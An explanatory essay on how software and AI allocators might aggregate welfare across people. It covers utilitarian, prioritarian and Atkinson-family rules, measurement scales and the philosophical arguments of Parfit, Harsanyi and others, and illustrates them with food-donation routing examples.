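# Specifying how AI systems aggregate welfare across people: concave and prioritarian functions

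## Adding up welfare: sums, concave functions and priority to the worse off

A social welfare function is a rule that turns a list of individual welfare levels into one ranking or score. Welfare here means how well a person's life or outcome goes for that person, expressed as a number. Economists use social welfare functions to compare taxes and public programmes, and philosophers use them to state theories of fair distribution exactly. Engineers now need them too, because software helps decide who gets what. The simplest rule adds up everyone's welfare. A concave or prioritarian rule also adds, but it first transforms each person's number. The transformation makes a benefit count for more the worse off its recipient is, and whoever specifies the rule has to choose how much more.

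### One donation, two neighbourhoods

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations that serve people in need. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) helped it design an algorithm to choose which organisation receives each donation. Employees had been choosing by hand, sometimes for over 100 donations each in a day. They often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. Automatically sending each donation to the nearest organisation would reduce driving, but the food would tend to stay in wealthier areas, where donors tend to be. Automation can also create gaps between areas. Tang, Raman and colleagues (2025) report in *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* that an earlier algorithm for alerting volunteers reached a completion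 rate of almost 90% in regions such as downtown but only 40% in some outer suburbs.

Suppose the program can send a single food donation to either of two neighbourhoods, each treated as one person to keep the arithmetic short. The numbers are invented. The nearer neighbourhood is at welfare 5 and the farther one is at 1. The donation would reach the nearer neighbourhood quickly and in full, raising its welfare to 16. It would reach the farther one after a long drive, with some of the food spoiled, and raise its welfare to 5. The program therefore chooses between (16, 1) and (5, 5).

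Code that sends the food to the nearer neighbourhood puts a gain of 11 there ahead of a gain of 4 for much worse-off people across town, and code that sends it across town does the reverse. This is true even if the program uses only distances and has no measure of welfare. One choice is not enough to determine a whole rule, and a long run of nearest-first choices may fit no sensible rule, because the van would still go to the nearer neighbourhood if people there were better off and also gained less from the food.

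### The sum, the minimum and the ground between them

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, illustrate two classic rules with an even smaller pair, (3, 0) and (1, 1). The utilitarian rule adds the levels, so it ranks (3, 0) higher, with a total of 3 against 2. The egalitarian rule, as they define it, takes the minimum, so it ranks (1, 1) higher, with a minimum of 1 against 0. Using only the minimum ties (16, 1) with (5, 1), although one person is far better off in (16, 1) and nobody is worse off. Leximin breaks such ties by giving absolute priority to the worst off, then to the next worst off, and so on.

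A sum counts a unit of welfare equally whoever receives it, while leximin ranks the tiniest gain to the worst-off person above any gain, however large, to any number of better-off people. Many philosophers want something in between, and the best-known statement of such a view is Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture he gave in 1991. Parfit starts with Thomas Nagel's case of a parent who has one healthy, happy child and one with a painful handicap. The family could move to the city, where the handicapped child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish and gain substantially more than the other child would from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the worse-off child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh that urgency. Parfit generalized this into the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters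 more the worse off they are.

"Worse off" here refers to a person's absolute level of welfare. Parfit compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. In the same way, a benefit to a badly-off person matters just as much when nobody else is better off. Separability, the matching formal condition, requires that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better.

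A prioritarian can apply a priority weighting function f to each person's welfare and add up the results: f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ). The function always increases, so a gain to anyone is an improvement. It is also strictly concave, so each further unit of welfare adds less to the total than the one before. With the square root as f, raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total, while raising someone from 16 to 17 adds 0.12. For a utilitarian, f is a straight line, so both gains add the same amount. A function that is strictly concave up to some level and linear above it gives no priority among people who are all above that level.

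### The Atkinson family

Any increasing, strictly concave f yields a prioritarian rule, which leaves an enormous choice. The standard way to narrow it, as Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, describe, is the Atkinson form, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. It has a single parameter γ, the degree of priority:

f(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w at γ = 1.

The Atkinson rule is the utilitarian sum at γ = 0, and its ranking approaches leximin as γ grows. Machine-learning researchers usually write the same family as a power mean with exponent p, which raises each person's welfare to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. At p = 0 the power mean is defined as the geometric mean. With equal weights, the power mean ranks distributions as the Atkinson rule does, with p = 1 − γ. Pardeshi and colleagues also allow unequal weights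 and values of p above 1, which correspond to a negative γ and favour the better off.

The power mean is the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. In the donation example, (5, 5) is therefore better whenever the power mean of (16, 1) is below 5.

| Rule | γ | p | Score of (16, 1) | Score of (5, 5) | Ranked higher | Power mean of (16, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
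| Sum | 0 | 1 | 17 | 10 | (16, 1) | 8.5 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4.47 | (16, 1) | 6.25 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 0 | 2.77 | 3.22 | (5, 5) | 4 |
| Minus the reciprocal | 2 | −1 | −1.06 | −0.40 | (5, 5) | 1.88 |
| Minimum | towards infinity | towards minus infinity | 1 | 5 | (5, 5) | 1 |

(The Atkinson formula at γ = 0.5 is twice the square root. Doubling every score leaves the ranking alone, and so do the negative scores at γ = 2.)

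With this family of functions, the van crosses town only if the designer sets γ above about 0.76. At lower values, the food stays near the donor.

γ also determines how much more a small gain counts for a person at half another's welfare level. At γ = 0 it counts the same for both. At γ = 1 it counts twice as much for the worse-off person, and equal percentage gains count equally, so going from 2 to 4 is worth as much as going from 8 to 16. At γ = 2 the small gain counts four times as much. In general the factor is 2 to the power γ, which is 1,024 at γ = 10. These ratios are exact only for very small gains, because the weight on each further bit of welfare falls as a person's welfare rises. At γ = 2, for example, a full unit to someone at 5 counts 3.7 times as much as a full unit to someone at 10. Even a large γ falls well short of leximin when people are nearly equal, since at γ = 10 someone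 1% worse off than another person gets only about 11% more weight.

A generalized Gini rule is a weighted sum of welfare in which each person's weight depends on their welfare rank, and worse-off people get at least as much weight as better-off people. With a weight of 3 on the worse-off neighbourhood and 1 on the other, (5, 5) scores 20 and (16, 1) scores 19.

### Money, welfare and scores

Everything so far has assumed that the numbers inside f measure welfare. In practice people often put in something else, and the answer changes.

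Money and food usually do more good for people who have little of them. If a poorer household would gain more welfare from a crate of food, a utilitarian would already give it the crate, because that produces the larger sum. Prioritarians also give less weight to gains in welfare itself when they go to people who are better off. Parfit says the units in his examples are equal benefits, so a rise from 9 to 10 does a person roughly as much good as a rise from 99 to 100, but he claims that the rise from 9 to 10 matters more. He adds that the diminishing usefulness of resources is an empirical generalisation with exceptions, since better-off people sometimes get more out of a resource. The diminishing importance of welfare is instead a moral claim, which has no exceptions for someone who accepts the Priority View.

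The discount for food's diminishing usefulness multiplies with the discount that gives priority to the worse off. Suppose a household's welfare is the square root of the number of crates it receives, so that 4 crates give welfare 2 and 16 crates give welfare 4. A little extra food then adds twice as much welfare for the poorer household as for the richer one, so a utilitarian gives it twice the weight. A prioritarian with γ = 2 multiplies that weight by four, because the poorer household has half the welfare, for a total of eight. A programmer who skipped the welfare step and put crates straight into the Atkinson formula with γ = 2 would get a weight of sixteen. Conversely, an observer who sees only the allocations can't tell whether someone who adds up square roots of crates is a prioritarian with γ = 0.5 or a utilitarian who thinks food has diminishing usefulness.

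Software often uses a score as a proxy for welfare. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as allocators of work, and its simulation measures a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks it has received. Lee and colleagues fitted a "utility" to each participant's choices between pairs of possible recipients, but this measures how strongly the participant favours a destination, not how well anyone there fares. The same problem arises with a reward model, the component of language-model training that predicts which outputs people will like. Sometimes the data for a better measure are incomplete. According to Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, its tool for dispatchers moves nonprofits up the list if they are close to the donor or have gone a while without a delivery. It leaves out food insecurity by postal area,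 arguably the closest of the candidate measures to welfare, because those figures have geographical gaps.

Applying a concave function to a proxy for welfare gives priority to people who score low on the proxy. Whether those people are badly off depends on how closely the proxy correlates with welfare, and no choice of γ can make up for a weak correlation.

### Ratio scales and the meaning of zero

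Adler and Decancq (2022), in *Well-Being Measurement*, treat constructing welfare numbers that are comparable between people as a task in itself. The Atkinson rule also requires the numbers to be on a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero and leaves only the size of the unit arbitrary. Length has such a scale, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or inches. But a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because zero on the Celsius scale only marks where water freezes.

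An Atkinson ranking does not depend on the unit in which welfare is measured. It satisfies ratio-scale invariance, the condition that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number never changes the ranking. Moving the zero, however, can change the ranking. In the donation example, adding 10 to every level turns (16, 1) and (5, 5) into (26, 11) and (15, 15), although the two neighbourhoods are no better or worse off than before. The logarithm, which ranks by the product of the levels, places (5, 5) first before the shift, by 25 to 16, but places (26, 11) first after it, by 286 to 225. The sum and the minimum give the same rankings as before, so the shift is a problem only for the rules between them, which are the ones a prioritarian wants.

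So the zero has to represent a particular level of welfare. One candidate is a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person who lives it, but people could reasonably place it elsewhere, and Adler and Treich list the specification of the ratio scale among the *normative* choices that the approach requires. The choice matters a great deal at low levels of welfare. When γ is 1 or more, f falls without limit as welfare approaches zero, so a distribution with even one person at zero ranks below every distribution in which everyone has positive welfare. For example, (3, 0) ranks below not only (1, 1) but also (0.001, 0.001). The family can't be used for welfare below zero. Pardeshi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all utilities are positive. The problem is worse for scores fitted to pairwise choices, because such choices reveal only differences between scores, and the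 fitting software sets the zero arbitrarily.

### Who sets the degree of priority

Even with a sound measure of welfare that has a meaningful zero, a designer must still decide how much priority to give the worse off. Parfit left this open on purpose. On his view, sufficiently large benefits to better-off people can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and to decide what is sufficient "we must simply use our judgement". A parent choosing between the city and the suburb can use judgement this way, and so can a dispatcher who reads down Food Rescue Hero's list and makes a call.

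A program that runs unattended needs the judgement written into it beforehand, as a value of γ or some other explicit rule. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a platform in Indiana that has matched rejected truckloads of food to food banks since April 2024. The platform compares the food bank nearest the driver's starting point with the one nearest the destination, and picks whichever has so far received less food per person served. A human steps in only after five refusals. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) compares several versions of max-min fairness, while earlier studies of food distribution use a weighted mix of fairness and efficiency, or α-fairness, which is the Atkinson family with α in place of γ.

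Lee and colleagues think that no balance between equity and efficiency is fundamentally right, and that optimisation alone cannot find one. Someone still picks a number to set the balance, perhaps while thinking about a small decision such as where to send a van-load of bread, and the code then applies that number to every larger decision it handles.

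## Philosophical arguments for and against a concave rule

Choosing a value of γ assumes that f should be curved. Utilitarians deny this, and some philosophers who want to favour the worse off would rather justify doing so on the grounds that inequality is bad. Most of their arguments rely on small cases with one or two people and some uncertainty.

### Levelling down

Telic Egalitarians, in Parfit's terminology, believe that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Any plausible version of their view also gives weight to total welfare. But they must regard any change that removes an inequality as good in one way, however it comes about. Suppose half of a population is blind and a disaster then blinds the other half, helping nobody. A Telic Egalitarian can call this a catastrophe overall, but must also call it an improvement in one way, because it removes the inequality.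 Parfit reports that many people find this implication absurd, and he calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

A concave rule has no such implication. When some people lose and nobody gains, the sum of f falls, and the rule has no separate term for inequality that could offset the fall. Prioritarians still often favour more equal distributions, but only because a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.

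Parfit also argues that priority can explain judgements usually attributed to a belief in equality. He imagines the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with half of humanity at a welfare level of 100 and the other half at 200, unaware of each other. Someone may judge that it would be better if everyone were at 145, although the average would be lower. The inequality can't be causing envy or domination, so an egalitarian who agrees has to say that a gap between two groups of strangers is bad in itself, while a prioritarian only has to say that a rise from 100 to 145 matters more than a fall from 200 to 145.

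Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, adds a case with no inequality in it. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer one minute of it. The billion minutes come to about 1,900 years, against 1,500 in the first hell, so a utilitarian ranks the second as worse. Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. An egalitarian can't explain why, since everyone in each hell is equally badly off, but a prioritarian can count each minute of agony for more when it falls in a much worse life. (The case needs an f that curves below zero, where the Atkinson formula does not apply.)

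The levelling-down objection to equality is forceful but not decisive, as Parfit himself says in the 2012 paper. Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority, or what?*, argues that priority is no substitute for equality. Anyone who thinks it unfair that one child starts life with far better prospects than another is objecting to the gap between them. If a rule values each person's welfare separately, by its absolute level, it does not account for that objection.

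### Competing claims

The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues for a concave rule in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012) and *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019), based on the claims of the people a choice affects. A person has a claim in favour of whichever outcome leaves them better off, and no claim if their welfare is the same in both. The claim is stronger the more welfare they stand to gain. According to Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, Adler also holds that when two people could gain equally, the one who is already worse off has the stronger claim.

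Suppose a program can give one unit of welfare to someone at level 1 or to someone at level 5. The gains are equal, so the unit goes to the person at level 1, who is worse off. This judgement underlies the Pigou-Dalton principle for welfare, and an additive rule can respect it at every level only if f, the function applied to each person's welfare, is strictly concave. The claims framework also supports separability, because people whose welfare stays the same have no claims. When a change levels people down, every claim counts against it.

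A utilitarian can agree that people have claims but hold that only the size of the gain affects a claim's strength. Stefánsson notes that the philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves both doubt arguments based on claims. Much of the appeal of these arguments comes from imagining having to explain the choice to each person. "You were already better off" sounds like a reason the better-off person should accept, and the worse-off person has no similar reason to accept the opposite choice.

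### Harsanyi's theorem

Calibration arguments, which draw large conclusions from small tradeoffs, lend the utilitarian sum some indirect support. The main argument for it is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns prospects, meaning options whose outcomes may be uncertain. In its usual modern form it has three premises:

1. One prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person higher expected welfare, which is the average of the possible levels weighted by their probabilities.
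2. Each outcome has an overall value, and one prospect is better overall than another exactly when its expected overall value is higher.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

Economists call the third premise ex ante Pareto. Together the premises imply that overall value is a weighted sum of people's welfare. If the ranking also treats everyone alike, and units of welfare are comparable between people, the weights are equal and overall value is the utilitarian sum.

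In outline, the proof starts from the third premise, which implies that the overall value of a prospect depends only on the list of people's expected welfare levels. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, the second premise implies that the value of the toss is halfway between the values of the two prospects. Each person's expected welfare is also halfway between its two levels. So a list halfway between two others always has a value halfway between theirs, and the same reasoning works for a coin with any bias. Only a straight-line function behaves like this. The square root fails even with one person, since the square root of 50 is 7.07, while the halfway point between the square roots of 0 and 100 is 5.

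Harsanyi's other argument for the same conclusion is that someone choosing rules from self-interest, with an equal chance of being anyone, would pick the rule that makes average welfare highest. Parfit answers in the 2012 paper that self-interest plus impartiality is already roughly utilitarianism, so the premise is too close to the conclusion to support it. He makes the same objection to ex ante Pareto, which is based only on what each person should want for their own sake and so leaves out any impartial reason to help whoever turns out worse off.

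### Before or after the average

A prioritarian has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Which one depends on whether software that ranks uncertain options applies f before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. An ex post rule applies f to each person's final welfare in each possible outcome, adds the results, and then averages the totals. An ex ante rule averages each person's welfare first, then applies f to those averages and adds the results. Prioritarians usually choose the ex post rule and reject ex ante Pareto.

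In Parfit's example, one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is very badly off, at 10, and the other is very well off, at 80. Each is equally likely to be the badly-off one. Act X would raise the badly-off man to 20, and Act Y would raise the well-off man to 91. The scores below use the square root as f.

| Act | If Tom is badly off (Tom, Ted) | If Ted is badly off (Tom, Ted) | Expected welfare of each | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
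|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20, 80 | 80, 20 | 50 | 14.14 | 13.42 |
| Y | 10, 91 | 91, 10 | 50.5 | 14.21 | 12.70 |

The ex post rule rejects Y even though Y is better in expectation for both Tom and Ted. Within the Atkinson family, any γ above about 0.054 produces this result, so the function need not be strongly concave.

Parfit accepts the result and credits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with first noticing the conflict. We know that Y would actually be worse for one of the two men, who would be left at 10. If we knew that this man was Tom, most people who aren't utilitarians would choose X, and Parfit sees no moral difference when we don't know which man it is.

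The ex ante rule ranks Y above X while it is uncertain which man is badly off. Suppose a phone call would reveal which man it is. Whatever the answer, the rule would then rank X above Y, because it gives the same ranking as the ex post rule once nothing is uncertain. It therefore violates State Dominance, the condition that an option is better if its outcome is better however the world turns out. Harsanyi's second premise implies State Dominance, so the ex ante rule violates that premise too.

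The ex post rule satisfies State Dominance but ignores how chances are spread between people. In Stefánsson's example, Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the next year and Bogart has a 67% chance. They are alike in every other morally relevant way, and we can raise one man's chance by ten percentage points. Stefánsson thinks we clearly should help Ahmed, and defends a Pigou-Dalton principle for chances that favours the person more likely to die. But the two chances add up to about 1.27 whichever man we help, and both men would be equally well off if they survived, so the expected sum of f is the same either way, whatever f we choose.

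An ex post rule also ranks tossing a coin for the only available kidney no higher than giving it directly to one of the two people who need it. Stefánsson traces this problem to a 1967 paper by the economist Peter Diamond. The rule is also indifferent in a case where the money that would rescue one trapped miner could instead raise the survival chances of 100 others from 98% to 98.98%. Both options save 0.98 lives in expectation. Stefánsson would rescue the trapped miner, but his principle implies this only with a further assumption about adding up small benefits.

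One solution is to count unfair treatment as part of the outcome, perhaps as a harm to the person who never had a chance at the kidney. An ex post rule can then prefer the coin toss. Stefánsson regards this as a modelling choice that nobody can conclusively defend or refute. He prefers to give up State Dominance, because it can require an impartial planner to ignore people's attitudes to risk. For example, Ann likes taking risks with her own welfare and Bell dislikes it. One option gives Ann an even chance of 30 or 70 and Bell 50 for certain, and the other swaps their positions. Both women prefer the first. But in each state the two options give the same two welfare levels with the names swapped, so an impartial planner who accepts State Dominance must be indifferent. Applying f to each woman's expected welfare would not help, because that expected welfare is 50 under both options.

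Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, argues that prioritarianism can recommend acts that increase inequality, lower total welfare and make things worse for everyone ex ante. An invented example shows how this can happen with an ex post rule. Two people are either both at 10 or both at 80, with equal probability. One act would give 9 units to one of them at random if they are badly off. Another would give 5 units to each if they are well off. The first act offers each person an expected gain of 2.25 and the second 2.5, and only the first creates inequality. The square-root rule still ranks the first act higher, because that act adds 0.60 to the expected score and the second adds 0.28. Parfit's defence of X is weaker here, since nobody is certain to be badly off.

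### Choosing for one person

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object to how prioritarians handle choices that affect a single person. Agmon and Hitchens (2019), in *Prioritarianism*, restate the objection with two versions of Nagel's family, in which a morally motivated stranger must choose between the city and the country. In the first version, a disabled child and an able-bodied child must live together. The disabled child would have a welfare of 40 in the city and 20 in the country, and the able-bodied child would have 50 in the city and 90 in the country. In the second version, there is one child, who is equally likely to turn out disabled or able-bodied, and her welfare in each case would be the same as that of the corresponding child in the first version.

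A prioritarian compares f(40) + f(50) with f(20) + f(90) for the two children, and half of each sum for the one child, so for any f she reaches the same verdict in both cases. If f is the logarithm, she chooses the city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the cases differ. If the single child moves to the country, turns out disabled and asks why, the stranger can answer that the country gave her the higher expected welfare, 55 against 45. In the two-child case, the stranger can only tell the disabled child that the move was meant to benefit a sibling who was already better off than he was. On their view, prioritarians ignore the unity of a person's life by treating her possible futures as if they belonged to different people.

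The objection supports giving the worse off extra weight only when different people's interests conflict. It does not support simply summing welfare, because a utilitarian also treats the two cases alike, choosing the country in both. Voorhoeve, in *Why health related inequalities matter*, rejects leaving one patient much worse off than another for a modest gain in total welfare. Agmon and Hitchens note that the philosopher David McCarthy also takes the one-person case to refute prioritarianism, but he concludes in favour of utilitarianism and denies that the two cases differ.

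Parfit replies by returning to the case of Tom and Ted, where Otsuka agrees that we should choose X. If Ted is removed, Tom still faces the same chances and possible gains, and if we choose Y and he turns out badly off, he can make the same complaint. Parfit can't see why Ted's absence would make that complaint unjustified. In their *Reply to Crisp*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve discuss an intermediate case, in which nobody yet knows who will have the severe impairment. A doctor can then justify to each person the decision to treat the slight impairment by appealing to that person's own expected welfare, which is impossible once it is known who will have the severe one.

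Parfit also notes that we often think it wrong to take risks for other people that they could reasonably take for themselves. A doctor treating an unconscious patient might rightly guard against the worse condition. If the patient is awake and prefers to take the risk, the doctor should respect that preference, and a prioritarian who also values autonomy can agree.

Agmon and Hitchens base their own reply on autonomy, since deferring to what a person wants for herself would explain why one-person choices are different. Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to rule out this explanation by making the child too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens answer that her welfare numbers then can't come from her preferences either and must come from a list of things that are good for anyone. If rational people can also differ widely in how much risk they accept, the stranger cannot say that prudence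 favours the country. The objection then troubles only prioritarians who accept such a list and who either think that rational attitudes to risk fall in a narrow range or use very steep weights themselves.

Other defenders narrow the scope of prioritarianism. O'Neill (2012) argues in *Priority, Preference and Value* that prioritarians can distinguish personal from impersonal value, or can harmlessly accept that it is reasonable to maximise one person's expected welfare. Porter (2012) argues in *In Defence of the Priority View* that even if prioritarianism disregards the unity of the individual, this does not straightforwardly count against it as a view about distributive justice. A designer could follow them by applying f when dividing things between people and maximising expected welfare when a decision affects only one person. It would be awkward, though, to explain to that person why the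 answer changes when someone else is also affected.

Another of Otsuka's cases favours priority. Either Ann or Bob will exist, with equal probability, but not both. In the version in Nebel's *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People* (2017), one option gives whoever exists a welfare of 49. The other gives Ann 0 if she exists and Bob slightly more than 98 if he does. The safe option seems better, because nobody could tell Ann that the gamble had been in her interest. A concave rule gives this verdict, but egalitarianism seems unable to, because only one person will exist and so nobody will be worse off than anyone else. O'Brien's *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (2026) re-examines this apparent asymmetry. The case is not decisive for prioritarians because, as Nebel points out, the same rule would also choose the safe option if both futures were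 Ann's.

### What the welfare numbers measure

Whether Y is better in expectation for Tom depends on how his welfare levels of 10 and 91 are measured. The standard method uses expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. A terrible life is set at 0 and a splendid one at 100. A third life is at 50 if a fully rational person, concerned only with the interests of whoever would live these lives, would be indifferent between that life for certain and a fair coin toss between the other two. On this scale, a prospect with higher expected welfare is better for the person by construction.

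Broome, McCarthy and Greaves have all challenged prioritarians on this point. The Priority View holds that one benefit can matter more than another without being larger, so it needs a measure of size that is separate from how much a benefit matters. On the gamble scale, the size of a benefit is how much risk it would be rational to take for it. A concave f is still well defined on that scale, but using it means being more cautious on people's behalf than they would rationally be for themselves. Greaves argues that the intuition in favour of helping the worse off does not support this extra caution. Nebel finds it highly implausible that we should act against people's expected interests if we measure welfare on this scale, but much less implausible if we measure it differently.

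Changing the scale can turn one view into the other. Suppose welfare has a size that doesn't depend on risk, and that everyone rationally gambles so as to maximise the expected square root of their own welfare. The von Neumann–Morgenstern number for each life is then the square root of its welfare. Under Harsanyi's theorem we add up these square roots, which is the Atkinson rule with γ = 0.5. On these assumptions Tom would himself prefer X, and the conflict with ex ante Pareto would disappear at γ = 0.5. With a larger or smaller γ, the conflict would return in other choices, and no single f can match everyone's attitude to risk when people gamble as differently as Ann and Bell do. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a related objection to Harsanyi: his theorem yields a sum of utilities but doesn't show that those utilities measure how much welfare people have.

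Prioritarians need a way to measure welfare without using gambles. Nebel warns that "we must earn the right to represent well-being with numbers", and does not find a ready-made scale in intuition. According to Nebel, Greaves thinks prioritarians do better to take quantities of welfare as basic. Stefánsson points to a method that dates back to the mathematician Franz Alt's work in 1936. People compare changes, such as whether going from life A to life B is a bigger improvement than going from B to C. If the two improvements are equal, A, B and C can be assigned 0, 1 and 2. Enough consistent comparisons of this kind fix the numbers, except for the zero and the size of the unit, without involving risk.

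Measuring welfare by comparing improvements makes it meaningful to call f concave in welfare, provided that people can judge the sizes of improvements and not merely which lives they prefer. It does not make one person's units comparable with another's or set the zero that an Atkinson rule needs. Parfit assumes that we can separate the size of a benefit from how much it adds to the value of an outcome, and notes that egalitarians need the same distinction. Anyone writing the rule into software has to choose the measurement method and γ together, because applying a γ of 1 to scores from gambles is a different policy from applying it to scores from comparisons of improvements.

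### Whether f curves, and how much

Harsanyi's and Parfit's arguments address whether f should be concave, but not how concave it should be. Harsanyi's premises rule out any γ above zero, whether it is 0.01 or 10. Every strictly concave f avoids the Levelling Down Objection and gives the worse-off person the stronger claim when the possible gains are equal. Even Parfit's numerical examples leave γ open. Everyone in the equal version of his divided world is at 140 in the 1995 printing of his lecture, but at 145 in the reprint. An Atkinson rule ranks the equal version higher at 145 if γ is above about 0.58, but at 140 only if γ is above about 1.17. Parfit's argument is the same with either number.

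## How axioms and a single tradeoff can fix the whole rule

A designer who accepts that f is concave still has to choose a particular f. A standard method in economics combines a few formal conditions, called axioms, with the answer to a single question. The axioms narrow the possible rules to a family with one unknown number, and the answer determines that number. The result looks very precise given how little evidence it is based on, so it matters where the precision comes from.

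### From any ranking to a sum of f

*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) surveys the axioms for ranking lists of welfare levels. One of them, strong Pareto, has two parts. The first is that two outcomes are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both. This excludes any concern with how an outcome came about, unless that concern is already reflected in the welfare numbers. The second is that an outcome is better overall if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This excludes ranking outcomes by their lowest welfare level, which ties (16, 1) with (5, 1).

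Anonymity requires that swapping two people's welfare levels makes no difference, so (16, 1) and (1, 16) are equally good. This excludes rules that favour a particular person or neighbourhood. In machine learning, the numbers often describe groups of different sizes. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) therefore adapts the axiom by giving each group a weight, such as its share of the population. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) adds the requirement that splitting a group into two parts with the same welfare must not change the score.

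Continuity requires that if one distribution ranks strictly above another, small enough changes in welfare don't reverse the ranking. Leximin violates this requirement. It ranks (1, 100) above (1, 2), but the ranking reverses if the worst-off person in (1, 2) gains even a billionth of a unit.

Separability rules out many of the remaining rules, including every generalized Gini rule for three or more people except the plain sum. Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 1, from the worst off to the best off. Ann and Bob's welfare levels could be (4, 4) or (2, 8), and Cat's is the same either way. If Cat is at 10, Ann and Bob occupy the two lowest ranks, and their part of the score is 32 for (4, 4) and 34 for (2, 8). If Cat is at 0, they occupy the two highest ranks, and the scores are 16 and 14. Which option the rule favors therefore depends on Cat's welfare, and separability forbids this. Some egalitarians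 will welcome the dependence and reject separability, because they care about how Ann and Bob compare with everyone else.

Blackorby and colleagues prove that, with at least three people, a ranking satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity and separability if and only if it orders outcomes by the sum of f(w) across people, for some continuous, increasing f. The proof combines two older theorems. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that a continuous ranking can be represented by a numerical score. The economist W. M. Gorman showed that if every subgroup is separable from the rest, the score can be written as a sum of functions, one for each person. Anonymity then makes the function the same for everyone.

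Separability has this effect because it lets us use one person's gain to measure another's losses. Suppose raising Cat from 3 to 4 exactly makes up for Ann's falling from 10 to 8.5. The same gain to Cat might then make up for Ann's falling from 8.5 to 7.4. The two falls differ in size but are equally important. By repeating the comparison, we can divide Ann's whole scale into steps of equal importance, and f is the number of steps up to each welfare level. This works because Bob's welfare never affects the comparisons.

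The result requires at least three people. For two people, strong Pareto already implies separability, so the separability axiom adds nothing, and a Gini rule with weights of 3 and 1 satisfies all four conditions without being a sum of f. A program that only ever divided things between two neighbourhoods would need another reason to use a sum. Blackorby and colleagues offer one, the population substitution principle. It allows us to replace the levels in any subgroup with the single level that would be equally good if everyone in the subgroup had it. With the square root as f, for example, people at 1 and 9 are together as well off as two people at 4. If such replacements never change how the rule ranks outcomes, whatever the size of the population, the rule has to be a sum of f even for two people. Anyone who already treats a neighbourhood as one person should find this principle appealing.

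### From a sum of f to the Atkinson family

The four axioms do not require f to be concave. A rule that adds up the squares of people's welfare satisfies all of them and favours the better off. The Pigou-Dalton principle excludes this rule. It says that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes the outcome worse, as long as the first person does not end up worse off than the second. A unit taken from someone at 10 therefore cannot count for more than the same unit given to someone at 5. The same holds for every other pair of levels, so f can never get steeper as welfare rises. The strict version of the principle, which says that such a transfer is always an improvement, also excludes the utilitarian sum.

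Ratio-scale invariance removes nearly all concave functions. Under a sum of f, the relative importance of small gains to two people is the ratio of the slopes of f at their welfare levels. If multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number never changes the ranking, the ratio of the slopes at 5 and 10 must equal the ratio at 10 and 20, and at 50 and 100. The weight on one person relative to another can therefore depend only on how many times better off one of them is. The only continuous slopes with this property are powers of w, up to a constant multiple. Integrating a slope of w^(−γ) gives the Atkinson formula, and the Pigou-Dalton principle rules out a negative γ.

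All of this was already known in economics, and Cousins cites papers by Amartya Sen (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980) for the conditions up to separability. The 2021 paper adds two conditions on the score itself: doubling everyone's welfare must double the score, and a population with everyone at 1 must score 1. These conditions turn the sum into a power mean without changing its rankings. Cousins concludes that power means are "effectively the only reasonable family" of such functions.

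The axioms also extend a judgement about one transfer to others. In the 2023 paper, Cousins replaces the Pigou-Dalton principle with a much weaker one, which requires only that *some* transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off group, however small, is not harmful. Given the other axioms, this implies the full principle. Within the power-mean family, anyone who approves a single equalising transfer between two people rules out a negative γ, and so must approve every other such transfer at every level of welfare.

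The same paper tries to narrow γ further by looking at extreme cases. One optional axiom, that a gain to anyone always counts even if somebody else is at zero, requires γ to be below 1. Another, that the score must fall to zero as any group's welfare does, requires γ to be at least 1. A third, that one group's welfare, however high, can lift the score only to some finite level, requires γ to be above 1. For example, at γ = 2, a distribution with one person at 1 never becomes as good as (2, 2), however well off the other person is. Cousins motivates the second and third axioms with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gets so much welfare from resources that a utilitarian would give it everything. The first axiom contradicts the other two, so a designer can use these axioms to express a view about γ but not to discover which view is right.

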